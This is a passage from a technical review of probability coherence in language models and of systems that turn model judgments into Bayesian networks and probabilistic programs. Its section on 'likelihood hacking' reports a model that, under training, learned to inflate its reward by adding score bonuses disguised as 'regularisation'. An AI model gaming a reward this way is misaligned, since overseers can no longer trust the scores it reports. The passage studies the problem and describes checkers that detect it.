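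Coherent answers to the separate questions would average one third, but Jev's averaged 0.380. When asked whether the label was either of the other two, Jev gave answers that averaged 0.043 below the coherent two thirds. A pull towards 0.5 would produce two errors of nearly equal size, like these. It would also lower the answers to "Is it true that the label is not X?", but those were almost exactly right on average, so a simple pull is not the whole explanation.

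Rescaling the three "yes" probabilities to sum to one makes them coherent, but it does not make them match the multiple-choice answers. The average difference for the same label was 0.091 before rescaling and 0.096 after. A system that used the rescaled "yes" probabilities alongside the unchanged multiple-choice probabilities would have two coherent distributions that disagreed.

An ordinary language model's measured coherence also depends on how its probabilities are obtained. Li and colleagues obtained probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, in two ways: from the probability of "yes" as the next token, and from a number the model wrote out. They added the probability of each statement to that of its negation. The next-token totals fell short of one by 0.264 on average, while the written totals exceeded it by 0.054. With next-token probabilities, the model in effect rejected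 both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. The researchers had switched off the model's extended reasoning, so it might do better in normal use.

Filbry and colleagues asked models 30 groups of questions about real future events, both in separate chats and in a single chat. Ten groups paired an event with its opposite, ten paired two wordings of the same question, and ten used a series of six thresholds. In separate chats, more than half of the groups contained a violation for almost every combination of model and rule. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass by a certain date, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. In a single chat, the violation rate was 10% for Gemini, and Gemma 4 had one violation in 30 groups.

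These rates count a deviation of one percentage point the same as one of 20, and a series of six thresholds has 15 pairs in which a deviation can occur. At least one pair of wordings is also questionable. One question is whether courts will "block" certain postal voting restrictions, and the other is whether they will "strike down" those restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so the 70% and 60% that Qwen 2.5 gave could be coherent. The questions were the same in separate and shared chats, so their wording alone does not explain the large difference between the two.

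Andrews and Sarkar found the same effect with GPT-OSS. When one prompt contained all 14 questions, incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding would produce. Pairing each event with its opposite also reduced incoherence, but pairing events that were more loosely connected logically increased it. For Jev, sending all ten questions about an item in one request changed the answers no more than repeating a request did. Jev's design is not public, but this result suggests that it answers each question without using the others.

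Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, point out that a model may fail such a test because of the phrasing or the method, rather than a lack of ability. The shared-chat results support this, although answers within a chat may agree only because later ones follow an inaccurate first one.

Probabilities that are coherent within one answer can also be far from correct. Filbry and colleagues asked models to identify an invented protein from test results. On a simple version with one result, Gemma 4 gave the leading candidate a probability of 0.643 without extended reasoning and the correct 0.967 with it. On a harder version that called for a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro described running one, although it could not, and gave one protein 0.847 when the correct figure was about 0.26. Its four probabilities summed to one, so they would have passed a coherence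 check. When the researchers let Gemini run code, it wrote a correct simulation and gave 0.266.

### Which errors averaging can remove

Averaging reduces errors that change from one call to the next. If the noise in a gap has size $\sigma$ and is independent between calls, the average over $k$ calls has noise of about $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. Averaging over nine wordings would reduce the noise in GLM's gap from 0.53 to about 0.18 and in Gemini's from 0.50 to about 0.17. Averaging over more wordings would not change their persistent incoherence, which is 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini.

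Averaging answers to an identical prompt reduces incoherence less, because many models give nearly the same answer each time. In Andrews and Sarkar's study, 95% of GPT-OSS's answers were identical across five repetitions, so averaging them reduced incoherence only modestly. The sum of Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, and random variation between calls could account for only 0.013 of that. Averaging two calls lowered the difference to 0.063. Varying the wording might help more. Li and colleagues found that Jev's answers differed by 0.060 on average between two descriptions of the same event, "not X" and "either Y or Z", but they did not test ordinary paraphrases.

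Averaging over more samples doesn't reliably make a model's answers to related questions agree. Matta and colleagues found that as they drew more samples per question, calibration error fell but disagreements between rewordings became more common. One possible reason is that estimates from a few samples are coarse, so they often tie and hide differences that more precise estimates reveal. They also found that, with one way of measuring confidence, a model gave a statement a higher probability than something the statement implied in 31% of cases.

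When a model gives several estimates in one answer, it writes each number after seeing the ones before it, so averaging them is different from averaging separate calls. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked for several estimates of a probability at once, with or without a weight for each. On problems with exact Bayesian answers, asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. The weights themselves hardly mattered, since weighted and plain averages of the same estimates differed in error by only about 0.05 points.

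Averaging over different models might cancel some persistent errors, since Haiku's and Gemini's direct answers lean in opposite directions, but Potash did not test this. For a single model, correcting the errors that remain after averaging requires a different question format or a wrapper. Choosing between the direct and the decomposed answer then takes test questions with known answers.

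## Experiments with Bayesian networks built from language-model judgments

BIRD and ANCHOR, which build Bayesian networks from a language model's judgments, both outscored direct answers in their main test. But that test measured only whether a system ranked pairs of situations as people did, not whether its probabilities were accurate.

### From ratings to a probability

BIRD starts from a scenario with two opposite outcomes, such as building or not building a charging station at some site. The language model writes ten sentences for each outcome, describing situations that would make that outcome more likely. It then condenses the sentences into factors with a few possible values each, and labels each value as neutral or as favouring one of the outcomes. The system drops factors that make no difference.

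Next, the model rates 128 random combinations of values, with one value for each factor. Its seven possible ratings run from "very unlikely" to "very likely", with "neutral" in the middle, and Feng and colleagues convert them to 0, 20, 40, 50, 60, 80, and 100 percent.

The system gives each factor value a number $p_j$, nominally the probability of the outcome $O$ given that value alone. A product formula combines the numbers for a full set of values $f_1,\dots,f_n$:

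$$P(O\mid f_1,\dots,f_n)=\frac{\prod_j p_j}{\prod_j p_j+\prod_j(1-p_j)}$$

The numbers start at 0.75 for a favourable value, 0.5 for a neutral one and 0.25 for an unfavourable one. An algorithm then adjusts them until the formula's output is close to the model's ratings, with a penalty if a value switches from favourable to unfavourable or the reverse.

Suppose a busy road has the number 0.8 and spare grid capacity has 0.7 (both invented). For a site with both, the formula gives 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or 0.90. For a new site, BIRD calls the model again to decide which factor values the description implies. It treats those values as certain and averages over the values of every other factor, with equal weights. If limited grid capacity has the number 0.3, a description that mentions only a busy road gets the average of 0.90 and 0.63, which is 0.77. If the description implies no factor value,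 BIRD returns "unknown".

The formula comes from a rule that Robert Bordley published in 1982 for combining probability assessments. BIRD's version sets the prior probability of each outcome at 50% and assumes that the list of factors is complete and that each factor has the same effect regardless of the others. Suppose the model rates a station as likely (80%) at a busy site with spare capacity and unlikely (20%) at all other sites. Under the last assumption, no choice of numbers can reproduce those ratings exactly, so the fitted numbers only approximate them.

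BIRD also makes two conflicting independence assumptions. Its product formula follows from Bayes' rule if the factors are independent given the outcome, but its averaging step treats them as independent when the outcome is unknown. If both factors matter, these assumptions can't both hold exactly. A busy road would make a station more likely, and a station would make spare grid capacity more likely, so the road and the grid would not be independent. This is why the network gives 0.77 for a busy road alone, although the fitted number for a busy road is 0.8. The answers computed from one such network are still coherent, but the fitted numbers are no longer the probabilities their labels imply.

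### What "30% better" measures

Feng and colleagues tested BIRD on 350 pairs of descriptions. Both descriptions in a pair supported the same outcome, and people had judged which one supported it more, or whether they supported it equally. Each system gave a probability for each description separately, and the researchers checked whether comparing the two probabilities led to the same judgment people had made. They scored the systems by F1 pooled over all the pairs, which here amounts to the share of pairs where the system agreed with people.

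| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.333 |
| GPT-4, reasoning and then stating a probability | 0.289 |
| Llama 3.1, reasoning and then stating a probability | 0.309 |
| GPT-4, shown both descriptions and asked to compare them | 0.540 |
| BIRD with Llama 3.1, using the share of factors that favour the outcome | 0.532 |
| BIRD with Llama 3.1, using the starting numbers without fitting | 0.568 |
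| BIRD with Llama 3.1, complete | 0.588 |

The advertised "30% better" is the gap of about 30 percentage points between BIRD and GPT-4 in this table, not a measure of how much closer BIRD's probabilities were to the truth. Squaring all of BIRD's probabilities, which would turn 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.6 into 0.36, would not change its score because their order would stay the same. The researchers first asked people for probabilities, but the seven annotators could not agree on them.

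Direct answers scored below chance, probably because models often gave both descriptions the same round number. People judged only 12.3% of the pairs equal. GPT-4 did much better when it could see both descriptions. Counting favourable factors scored 0.532, and fitting the numbers in the formula raised its score by only 0.02. Most of BIRD's advantage therefore seems to come from breaking the descriptions into factors, with a smaller contribution from the probability calculation.

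On the simpler task of choosing the likelier outcome, BIRD's advantage nearly disappeared. With Llama 3.1, it beat a vote over several reasoned answers by 1.5 to 1.7 points on three datasets. With Llama 2, it won by 2.4 points on one dataset and lost by 2.8 and 4.8 points on the other two. These comparisons left out the cases where BIRD returned "unknown". All the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are a poor guide to how BIRD would compare with current models.

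### ANCHOR's larger network

ANCHOR was designed to reduce the number of "unknown" answers. Its language model collects up to 80 short factors per scenario, and the system groups them by theme. Given a new description, the system finds the closest themes, then the closest factors within them. The model then votes on which of these factors the description supports.

A longer list contains more repetition. ANCHOR's list for a question about cooking noodles includes both "energy efficiency" and "energy and time efficiency". If each had the number 0.8, the product formula would treat them as separate evidence and give 0.94. ANCHOR therefore builds a second network, in which the model groups related factors under hidden variables. Arrows run from the outcome to each hidden variable and from there to its factors. If the two efficiency factors' hidden variable has a 70% chance of being true under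 the first outcome and 30% under the second, the factors together give 0.68, compared with 0.62 for one alone. The final answer is a weighted average of the two networks' answers.

*ANCHOR* (2026) reports results on an enlarged set of 530 pairs. With Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, the system scored 0.606, compared with 0.470 for asking the model directly for a probability. BIRD's original version scored 0.421 with the same model when "unknown" answers counted against it, which is worse than asking directly. A version forced to match at least one factor to every description scored 0.526.

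ANCHOR matched factors to 99.95% of descriptions, up from 87.77% for the original BIRD, and used about a quarter as many tokens as the forced version. However, the paper warns that the system may be replacing "unknown" answers with confident mistakes.

On four sets of 100 fact-checking claims, ANCHOR beat the best alternative using the same model by only 0.5 to 2.1 points. With so few claims, chance could produce differences of that size. ANCHOR did better on a test of reasoning about time, where it got 81.7% correct and BIRD got 75.4%. On a planning test, ANCHOR got 76.4%, while a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, got 85.0% just by reasoning and choosing an answer.

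### One number in two places

ANCHOR's simpler network is a *naive Bayes* model, which treats the factors as independent given the outcome. It requires the probability of each factor under each outcome, $P(f\mid O_1)$ and $P(f\mid O_2)$. ANCHOR instead prompts the language model for the reverse conditional probability, $\phi = P(O_1\mid f)$, and uses $\phi$ and $1-\phi$ in their place.

This looks like a mistake, but it is harmless here. If the two outcomes have equal prior probabilities, Bayes' rule gives:

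$$\frac{P(O_1\mid f_1,\dots,f_n)}{P(O_2\mid f_1,\dots,f_n)}=\prod_j\frac{P(f_j\mid O_1)}{P(f_j\mid O_2)}=\prod_j\frac{\phi_j}{1-\phi_j}$$

The answer depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities for each factor, and the substitution preserves that ratio, so the result is again BIRD's product formula. Suppose a rare factor appears in 8% of cases with the first outcome and 2% of cases with the second. Then $\phi$ is 0.8, and the substituted values, 0.8 and 0.2, have the same 4-to-1 ratio.

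The substitution would fail if ANCHOR also treated a factor's absence as evidence. The true ratio for absence is 0.92 to 0.98, which is almost neutral, but the substituted values would give 0.2 to 0.8. ANCHOR avoids this by ignoring factors that the description doesn't support.

The network with hidden variables uses $\phi$ again, this time as the probability of the factor when the hidden variable $L$ is true. The justification above does not carry over, because the model's answer was about the outcome and not about $L$. With the chances of 70% and 30% from before and a $\phi$ of 0.8, the network gives:

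$$P(O_1\mid f)=\frac{0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.2}{(0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.2)+(0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2)}=0.62$$

The language model gave a probability of 0.8 for the outcome given this factor, but the network built from that answer gives 0.62. The two probabilities always agree only if $L$ is certain under the first outcome and impossible under the second, which would make $L$ a copy of the outcome.

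The formula can even count evidence for one outcome as evidence for the other. Suppose a factor favours the second outcome, with a $\phi$ of 0.2, and its hidden variable is also more common under the second outcome, at 70% against 30%. The same calculation again gives 0.62 for the first outcome. This happens because the formula treats the factor as unlikely when the hidden variable is true, and so as more likely under the first outcome, where the hidden variable is usually false. The error does not arise if "true" means "favours the first outcome" for every hidden variable.

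### Where separate answers can still conflict

Averaging the two networks' answers can create incoherence that neither network has on its own. Take two invented networks for the charging station, each of which gives it a 50% chance overall:

| | Chance of a strong grid | Station, if the grid is strong | Station, if the grid is weak | Station overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
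| Network B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Average of the answers | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The averaged chance of a station is 50% before anyone checks the grid and 65% afterwards, whatever the check shows. Conditioning a single model on the result can't raise the chance in every case. A bettor could buy a $1 contract on the station for 50 cents, wait for the check and sell the contract back for 65 cents.

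Updating the weights as well fixes this. If the grid turns out to be strong, network B should get four times the weight of network A, because it assigned that result four times the probability. The chance of a station is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 50%. It is also 50% if the grid turns out to be weak.

ANCHOR uses fixed weights for each language model, giving the naive Bayes network 80% of the weight with Qwen2.5-32B and 50% with Qwen2.5-72B. A version with changing weights scored about the same, but it used a rough approximation in which each network's weight is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the network's probability for the first outcome. This favours the network whose probability is closer to 50%, which is not necessarily the one that better predicted the evidence.

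Matching descriptions to factors can also make probabilities conflict, and this affects BIRD too. Suppose the model matches "a site on a busy road" to the traffic factor alone, and the network gives 0.77. In two more calls, it matches "a site on a busy road with a café" and "a site on a busy road without a café" to both traffic and spare grid capacity, so each gets 0.90. Every such site either has a café or doesn't, so if both of those probabilities are 0.90, the first should be too. The network applied its table correctly each time, but the three matches are inconsistent. ANCHOR may make this worse, because it builds its hidden variables from the matched factors.

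### Filling in published networks

In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) compared probabilities elicited from language models directly with reference values. They kept the variables and arrows of 80 published networks, in fields from medicine to engineering, and asked the models to fill in the probability tables.

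They measured error by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero for a perfect match and large for confident mistakes. If the true probabilities of two values are 0.9 and 0.1, an answer of 0.7 and 0.3 has an error of 0.17 bits, an answer of 0.5 and 0.5 has an error of 0.53 bits, and an answer of 0.01 and 0.99 has an error of 5.5 bits.

All the models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, beat the strongest simple baseline, which was to use equal probabilities. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, which reason at length, did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts. Probabilities taken from the models' next-token predictions did worse than random numbers.

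The models could have seen these public networks in training. The collection also includes networks whose probabilities came from experts or were made up for demonstration, so a close match may only show that a model agrees with an expert, not that its probabilities are accurate.

Asking about each value of a variable separately gave better tables than asking for a whole row at once in seven of the eight models. Separate answers need not sum to one, so the researchers rescaled them. If a model gives 0.8 to "true" and 0.4 to "false", the table gets 0.67 and 0.33 and no longer shows that the answers were inconsistent. Rescaling does little to fix other inconsistencies. When Potash rescaled models' case probabilities before computing decomposed answers, the average gap between the decomposed and direct answers shrank by at most about a quarter.

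Nafar and colleagues also combined the elicited tables with data by treating them as imaginary observations. If a model gives probability $q_i$ to value $i$, and the data contain $c_i$ cases of it out of $n$ in that row, the combined probability is:

$$p_i=\frac{\alpha q_i+c_i}{\alpha+n}$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the number of observations the model's answer counts as. In the main comparison it was one divided by the size of the whole sample, so with three sampled cases the answer counted as a third of an observation, and a single real case would move a probability from 0.2 to 0.8. The elicited numbers therefore matter mostly in rows with no data. They were a better starting point than equal probabilities at every sample size, though with 10,000 cases the data alone did best.

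The researchers then used networks to classify cases in nine real datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight, random guessing averaged 0.50 and GPT-4o's direct reasoning averaged 0.54.

| Source of the probabilities | Arrows learned from data | Naive Bayes arrows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Ten cases alone | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Ten cases and GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.72 |
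| All training data alone | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| All training data and GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The gain with ten cases is statistically significant but may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the rest of the training data to choose $\alpha$. The gain with all the data is not significant. There were also large failures that the averages don't show. On a dataset of votes in the US House of Representatives, GPT-4o's tables alone scored 0.24 with the learned arrows, compared with 0.52 for random guessing and 0.94 for the data alone.

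### Elicited arrows and missing tests

Language models can also contradict themselves about a network's structure. *Scalability of Bayesian Network Structure Elicitation with Large Language Models* (2024) includes a prompt for when a model has said both that A directly affects B and that B directly affects A. The prompt explains that the network can't contain both arrows and asks which effect is stronger. The resulting graph is valid but no longer shows that the model gave both answers, or that there may be a real feedback loop.

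No published experiment appears to rebuild a BIRD or ANCHOR network from scratch and check whether the new network gives the same probabilities for the same cases. The closest evidence comes from *DMCD* (2026), in which a language model drafts a causal graph from descriptions of the variables. The graphs' accuracy scores generally varied little over ten runs, but graphs with the same score can have different arrows, and the comparison did not cover probabilities. *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (2025) announces a more direct comparison of repeated runs but leaves the results to a later paper.

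No one appears to have reversed the arrows of such a network and asked the model for the new probabilities. *A Backwards View for Assessment* (2013), first published in 1986, distinguishes the direction in which people naturally judge probabilities from the direction in which they use them. A doctor may find it easier to judge how often a disease causes a symptom, but needs the probability of the disease given the symptom. For ANCHOR, a basic test would be to ask for $P(f\mid O_1)$ and $P(f\mid O_2)$ as well as $\phi$, and check whether the ratios match.

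Researchers have made similar comparisons using language models alone. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) proposes measuring the correlation, on a logarithmic scale, between the updates a model makes and those its likelihoods imply. A high correlation does not guarantee coherence, since a model that always updated half as much as it should would have a perfect correlation. For *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o for priors, likelihoods and posteriors in a medical story, in two different orders. GPT-4o refused to give the likelihoods when that question came first, so a network that relied on them would have had missing entries in its probability tables.

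### Adding utilities

A system that recommends actions also needs to estimate how good each outcome would be. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) elicits both probabilities and utilities from a language model. For a farmer choosing a crop, the model lists uncertain factors and rates how likely each factor's possible values are, from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The system converts these ratings to probabilities, assumes that the factors are independent, and samples possible futures. The model then ranks combinations of a crop and a future in small batches. The system uses these rankings to estimate a utility for each combination and recommends the crop with the highest expected utility.

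In tests on farming and stock-picking decisions, DeLLMa was up to 40% more accurate than other ways of prompting the same models.

The utilities come from a *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance that option $i$ ranks above option $j$ is $e^{u_i}/(e^{u_i}+e^{u_j})$, where $u_i$ and $u_j$ are their utilities. The fitted utilities always form a consistent scale, even when the rankings are inconsistent. If the language model ranks apples above pears in one batch, pears above avocados in another and avocados above apples in a third, the fit gives all three the same utility, which hides the circular preference.

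Rankings also don't show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose one crop is certain to earn $100, and another has equal chances of earning $99 and $200. If the model ranks only these three results, the fitted utilities are evenly spaced with $100 in the middle, so the two crops tie, although the second earns almost $50 more on average. Ranking many more futures would reduce this distortion, because other results would fall between $100 and $200.

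## Experiments with probabilistic programs written by language models

BIRD and ANCHOR fit every question into a network of roughly the same shape. A language model that writes a probabilistic program also sets the shape, so it can include more detail but can make more kinds of mistakes. In experiments, these programs have reproduced human judgments well, but there is little evidence that they make answers more accurate, and programs written for the same question can give very different answers.

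Human programmers wrote the models in Church, a probabilistic programming language from 2008. In 2023, Wong and colleagues used a language model to translate ordinary sentences into probabilistic code. The texts they used stated all the relevant structure. In the Model Synthesis Architecture of 2025, the language model also has to supply any relevant structure the text leaves out.

### From a story to a program

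The architecture works in five steps, which Wong and colleagues illustrate with stories about sport:

1. The language model translates each sentence into a line of code. A report that Fey and Ollie lost the first race to Lane and Jamie becomes a condition that uses a function called `lost`, which does not exist yet.
2. The model describes the relevant background and adds facts that the story leaves out, for example that stronger athletes probably tend to try harder.
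3. It lists the variables in that description and notes which ones depend on which. The system produces eight versions of the description and the list, has the language model score them, and keeps the best.
4. The model writes a program that defines every variable and function, including `lost`. The system checks only that the program runs and returns answers.
5. A general algorithm runs the program repeatedly and keeps the runs that match the reported results. It answers all the questions from the same set of runs, so the answers about one story are coherent.

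A typical program stores each athlete's strength, so it stays the same in every race, but draws a new level of effort for each race. Many of the numbers come from the language model and are not checked against data. In one published program, for example, an athlete has a 5% chance of pulling a shoulder muscle in any match, which reduces their strength by 30%.

### A close match to people

To test the architecture, Wong and colleagues wrote stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and the biathlon. Each story reported the results of several matches and came with eight questions about how strong the athletes were, how hard they had tried (or how well they had shot) in a given match, and who would win a new one.

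In the first experiment, 78 people read stories that explained in detail how strength and effort decide a match. In the second, 80 people read shorter versions and had to fill in the details themselves. In the third, which left out the biathlon, 20 people wrote remarks that changed their own predictions, such as that an athlete had just had an energy drink. The researchers added nine of these remarks to stories and asked another 20 people to judge the resulting stories.

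Participants marked five points on a scale for every answer, which let them show how unsure they were. The architecture used Llama 3.1 70B to write ten programs per story. For the baselines, the same model answered the questions without a program, either directly or after reasoning in words (*chain of thought*).

The researchers compared average answers using R², the share of the variation in one set of answers that the other accounts for. They compared whole distributions using *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far the marks in one distribution would have to move to produce the other. On both measures, the architecture was generally about as close to the participants as one random half of them was to the other half. (People's answers varied a lot, which makes that standard easier to meet.)

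Both baselines usually fitted worse than the architecture, and the gap was largest in the third experiment. The gap was also larger for canoe racing than for tug-of-war, perhaps because similar tug-of-war puzzles had appeared in earlier papers and so might be in the model's training data. For the biathlon, the architecture and the baselines fitted about equally well.

These scores measure resemblance to human judgment, not accuracy. The athletes were invented, so the judgments can't be checked against real results, and a system that copied a human bias would score better than one that avoided it. However, the baselines tended to overreact to surprising results, which hints at a gain in accuracy over them. In one canoe story, athlete A usually beat athlete C but lost once. Both baselines rated C as particularly strong and expected C's team to beat A's, while people judged C to be weaker than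 average.

Wong and colleagues suggest that coherence may explain the better fit, but the experiments did not count contradictions in the baselines' answers, so they can't confirm this. The experiments also used Llama 3.1, a model from 2024. The researchers expected stronger reasoning models both to answer better directly and to write better programs, but the experiments don't show which improvement would be larger.

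### Weighting a thousand programs

A single program commits the system to one view of the problem. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, instead has a language model write many programs for the same question and combines their answers. Let $t$ be the user's description of the problem, $m$ a program, $x$ the data and $z$ the quantity to predict. The method defines one joint distribution:

$$p(z,x,m\mid t)=p(m\mid t)\;p(z,x\mid m)$$

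The factor $p(m\mid t)$ is the chance that the language model writes program $m$ for that description, and the program itself supplies $p(z,x\mid m)$. Conditioning on the data gives a weighted average of the programs' predictions:

$$p(z\mid x,t)=\sum_m w_m\,p(z\mid x,m),\qquad w_m\propto p(m\mid t)\,p(x\mid m)$$

Here $p(x\mid m)$ is the program's *marginal likelihood*, the probability it assigns to the data before being fitted to them. In practice the system samples programs from the language model. How often a program appears in the sample already reflects how likely the model is to write it, so each copy needs only its marginal likelihood as a weight.

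In Domke's simplest example, a user has recorded the weather for 22 days and wants to know whether it will rain on the next. The record runs 2 wet days, 5 dry, 3 wet, 9 dry and 3 wet. It rained on only 8 of the 22 days, or 36%. But neighbouring days had the same weather in 17 of 21 cases, or 81%, and the last three days were wet. (The paper puts the second figure at 14 of 21, which does not match its own data.)

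Of the 1,024 programs the language model wrote, 960 ran. Many treated the days as independent and predicted a chance of rain near 0.36, while others gave weight to the recent rain and predicted about 0.67. The plain average of all the programs' predictions was 0.573. The weighted average was 0.793, and nearly all of it came from one program, which allowed for patterns lasting several days.

Two invented programs show how the weights produce such a shift. One assumes that the days are independent, with an unknown chance of rain. The other assumes that each day repeats the previous day's weather with an unknown probability. Both start by treating every value of the unknown probability as equally likely.

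| | Probability given to the 22 days | Chance of rain next |
|---|---|---|
| Independent days | 0.00000014 | 0.375 |
| Days that tend to repeat | 0.0000038 | 0.783 |
| Plain average | | 0.58 |
| Weighted average | | 0.77 |

The program with repeating days made the actual record 28 times as probable, so it gets 28 times the weight.

Like ANCHOR's fixed weights, the plain average can make the answers before and after new evidence incompatible. Weighting by marginal likelihood prevents this, because every answer then comes from the joint distribution above. In principle, this extends coherence from one program to all the programs the language model might write for a given description.

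However, the system uses only a sample of those programs. Suppose the language model writes the kind of program that dominated the rain forecast once in every 1,024 attempts, on average. About 37% of batches of 1,024 programs would contain none of that kind, and the forecast would depend on the others. Domke's analysis shows that the number of programs needed grows with the gap between how likely the language model is to write each program and how much weight that program should get given the data.

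Many programs also fail to run:

| Problem | Programs written | Share that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Rain on the next day | 1,024 | 93.8% |
| Bias of a coin, three descriptions | 1,024 each | 82.8% to 96.6% |
| Temperatures in several cities | 1,024 | 71.9% |
| A candidate's popularity, from polls | 1,024 | 55.5% |
| Gold along a rod, 30 tests | 16,384 | 1.2% |
| Gold along a rod, 150 tests | 16,384 | 0.4% |

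The gold problem was hard partly because the data types were deliberately left out of its description. When so many programs fail, the remaining ones may be simpler than those that failed, which would unintentionally change the mix of models.

The evidence on accuracy is limited. With 150 tests on the rod, the weighted answer was clearly better than the plain average, but it was not obviously better for the polls and the temperatures. For the rain, even the next day's weather, if known, would be weak evidence of whether 0.573 or 0.793 was the better forecast.

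### When every program is wrong

Weighting by marginal likelihood works best if one of the programs is close to the truth. If all of them are wrong, it can still put nearly all the weight on one. A program that makes each of 20 observations 1.3 times as probable as another does will get about 190 times the weight, even if both are poor.

In a 2026 follow-up, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, including Domke, tried a different rule, *stacking*. Their paper, *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, chooses the weights that best predict each observation from the others, with a penalty for weights far from the original ones. ("M-open" means the true model is not among the candidates.)

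In an invented example, one program assigns the observed losses a probability of 0.9 in coastal counties and 0.1 in inland ones, and another program does the reverse. With 11 coastal and 9 inland counties, weighting by marginal likelihood gives the coastal program almost 99% of the weight, 81 times as much as the other program. Stacking without the penalty gives it 56%, which predicts losses across the 20 counties much better because neither program predicts well in both kinds of county.

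Bhide and colleagues tested the rule on real data on expected annual losses from natural hazards in US counties. For each hazard, a language model wrote 250 programs, the system fitted the usable ones to data from 20 counties, and the researchers scored the combined predictions on 10 others. The score is the logarithm of the probability density that the predictions assigned to the actual losses, so higher is better.

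| Hazard | Marginal-likelihood weights | Stacking weights | Score, marginal likelihood | Score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 100% on one program | 76% and 24% on two others | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flooding | 100% on one program | 59% on the same program, 41% on another | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 99.8% on one program | 33% on the same program, 67% on another | −177.922 | −177.897 |

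Stacking spread the weight as intended but did not improve the predictions. The flooding score is so low that at least one of the ten counties must have had a loss to which both mixtures assigned almost no probability. Stacking only reweights programs the language model has already written, so it cannot add a good one that is missing.

Stacking also loses some coherence. The mixture is a proper distribution at any one time, but its weights are not the programs' probabilities. When new data arrive, the system recomputes them by optimization rather than by Bayes' rule, so its earlier and later answers may not fit one joint distribution.

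### Programs that match no distribution

The proof that a program's answers are coherent assumes that the probabilities at every random choice sum to one. Widely used languages such as Stan and PyMC let programmers break this condition, because a program can add any number to its score. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when training rewards a language model for high marginal likelihoods.

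They say that a program *likelihood hacks* if the probabilities it gives to all possible data sets do not sum to one. No joint distribution over data and answers could then have produced them. A program can do this by adding a bonus to the score or by observing the same data twice. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and both are equally likely. One head should raise the chance that the coin favours heads from 50% to 80%. A program that counts the same head twice gives 94%. Its probabilities for the two kinds of coin still sum to one, so a check of its answers after the flip would miss the mistake.

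Karwowski and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, to write PyMC programs for three yes-or-no observations. These observations have only eight possible combinations, so the researchers could test whether a program's probabilities for all eight added up to one. By the fifth training step, one of the eight programs they checked in each of two runs failed this test. The highest failure rate in any check was 12.5% in one run and 20% in the other, though each check covered only five to ten programs.

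The highest-scoring programs gave the observed data a "probability" of more than 1,000 by adding bonus terms, sometimes under innocent names such as "regularisation". The prompt had listed the function for adding such terms as permitted, so the model did not have to discover it.

Without this training, the problem was rare. Across seven language models, an automatic classifier flagged fewer than 1% of programs. But in Large Language Bayes, a single program that inflated its marginal likelihood a thousandfold could receive nearly all the weight.

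Three restrictions prevent likelihood hacking. A program must observe each data point exactly once, may not add arbitrary terms to its score, and may use only distributions that sum to one. The probability it assigns to the data is then a product of one factor per data point, each conditional on the earlier points. Each factor sums to one over that point's possible values, so the product sums to one over all possible datasets. Karwowski and colleagues proved this for a small language and built checkers for PyMC and Stan based on similar restrictions.

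The PyMC checker rejected all 20 exploits in a test set, though the researchers had chosen exploits they already knew about. The restrictions also limit honest users. Of 1,163 existing Stan models, 62% met the restrictions with minor changes or none.

### Turning ordinary code into a distribution

*Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (Garg, Israel and colleagues, 2026) starts from ordinary code rather than a probabilistic language. Language models often solve math problems by writing a short Python program, and a wrong digit or operator gives a wrong answer. As the model writes, it assigns probabilities to the alternatives for every token. The method keeps these probabilities and turns selected tokens, such as digits and arithmetic operators, into random choices.

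In one example, the task is to add the smallest positive even number to the smallest prime. The model writes `0 + 2`, which is wrong because zero is not positive. The method replaces the 0 with a random digit, sampled using the model's probabilities at that point. Some of the resulting programs read `2 + 2`, which is correct. Producing these programs requires no further calls to the language model.

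The method assumes that later tokens do not depend on the ones it changes, but they often do. For example, a program might set the number of groups to 3 and later divide by 3. If the language model had written 2 for the number of groups, it would probably have divided by 2 as well. The method can change one number and leave the other, which makes the program inconsistent. Garg and colleagues prove that their samples converge to the language model's distribution over programs only if the assumption holds.

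Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved 82.7% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K when it wrote one program per problem. Adding five random variants of that program raised the score to 84.8% and took almost no computing time. When the model wrote five separate programs instead, it solved 91.2%. A verifier checked all the candidates, so extra attempts could raise the score but not lower it.

Accuracy improved because there were more candidates to check, and the experiments did not measure coherence. The distribution also describes which programs the language model might have written, so 70% of the variants returning 4 does not mean there is a 70% chance that 4 is right, unless the token probabilities happen to be calibrated.

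### Where programs can still disagree

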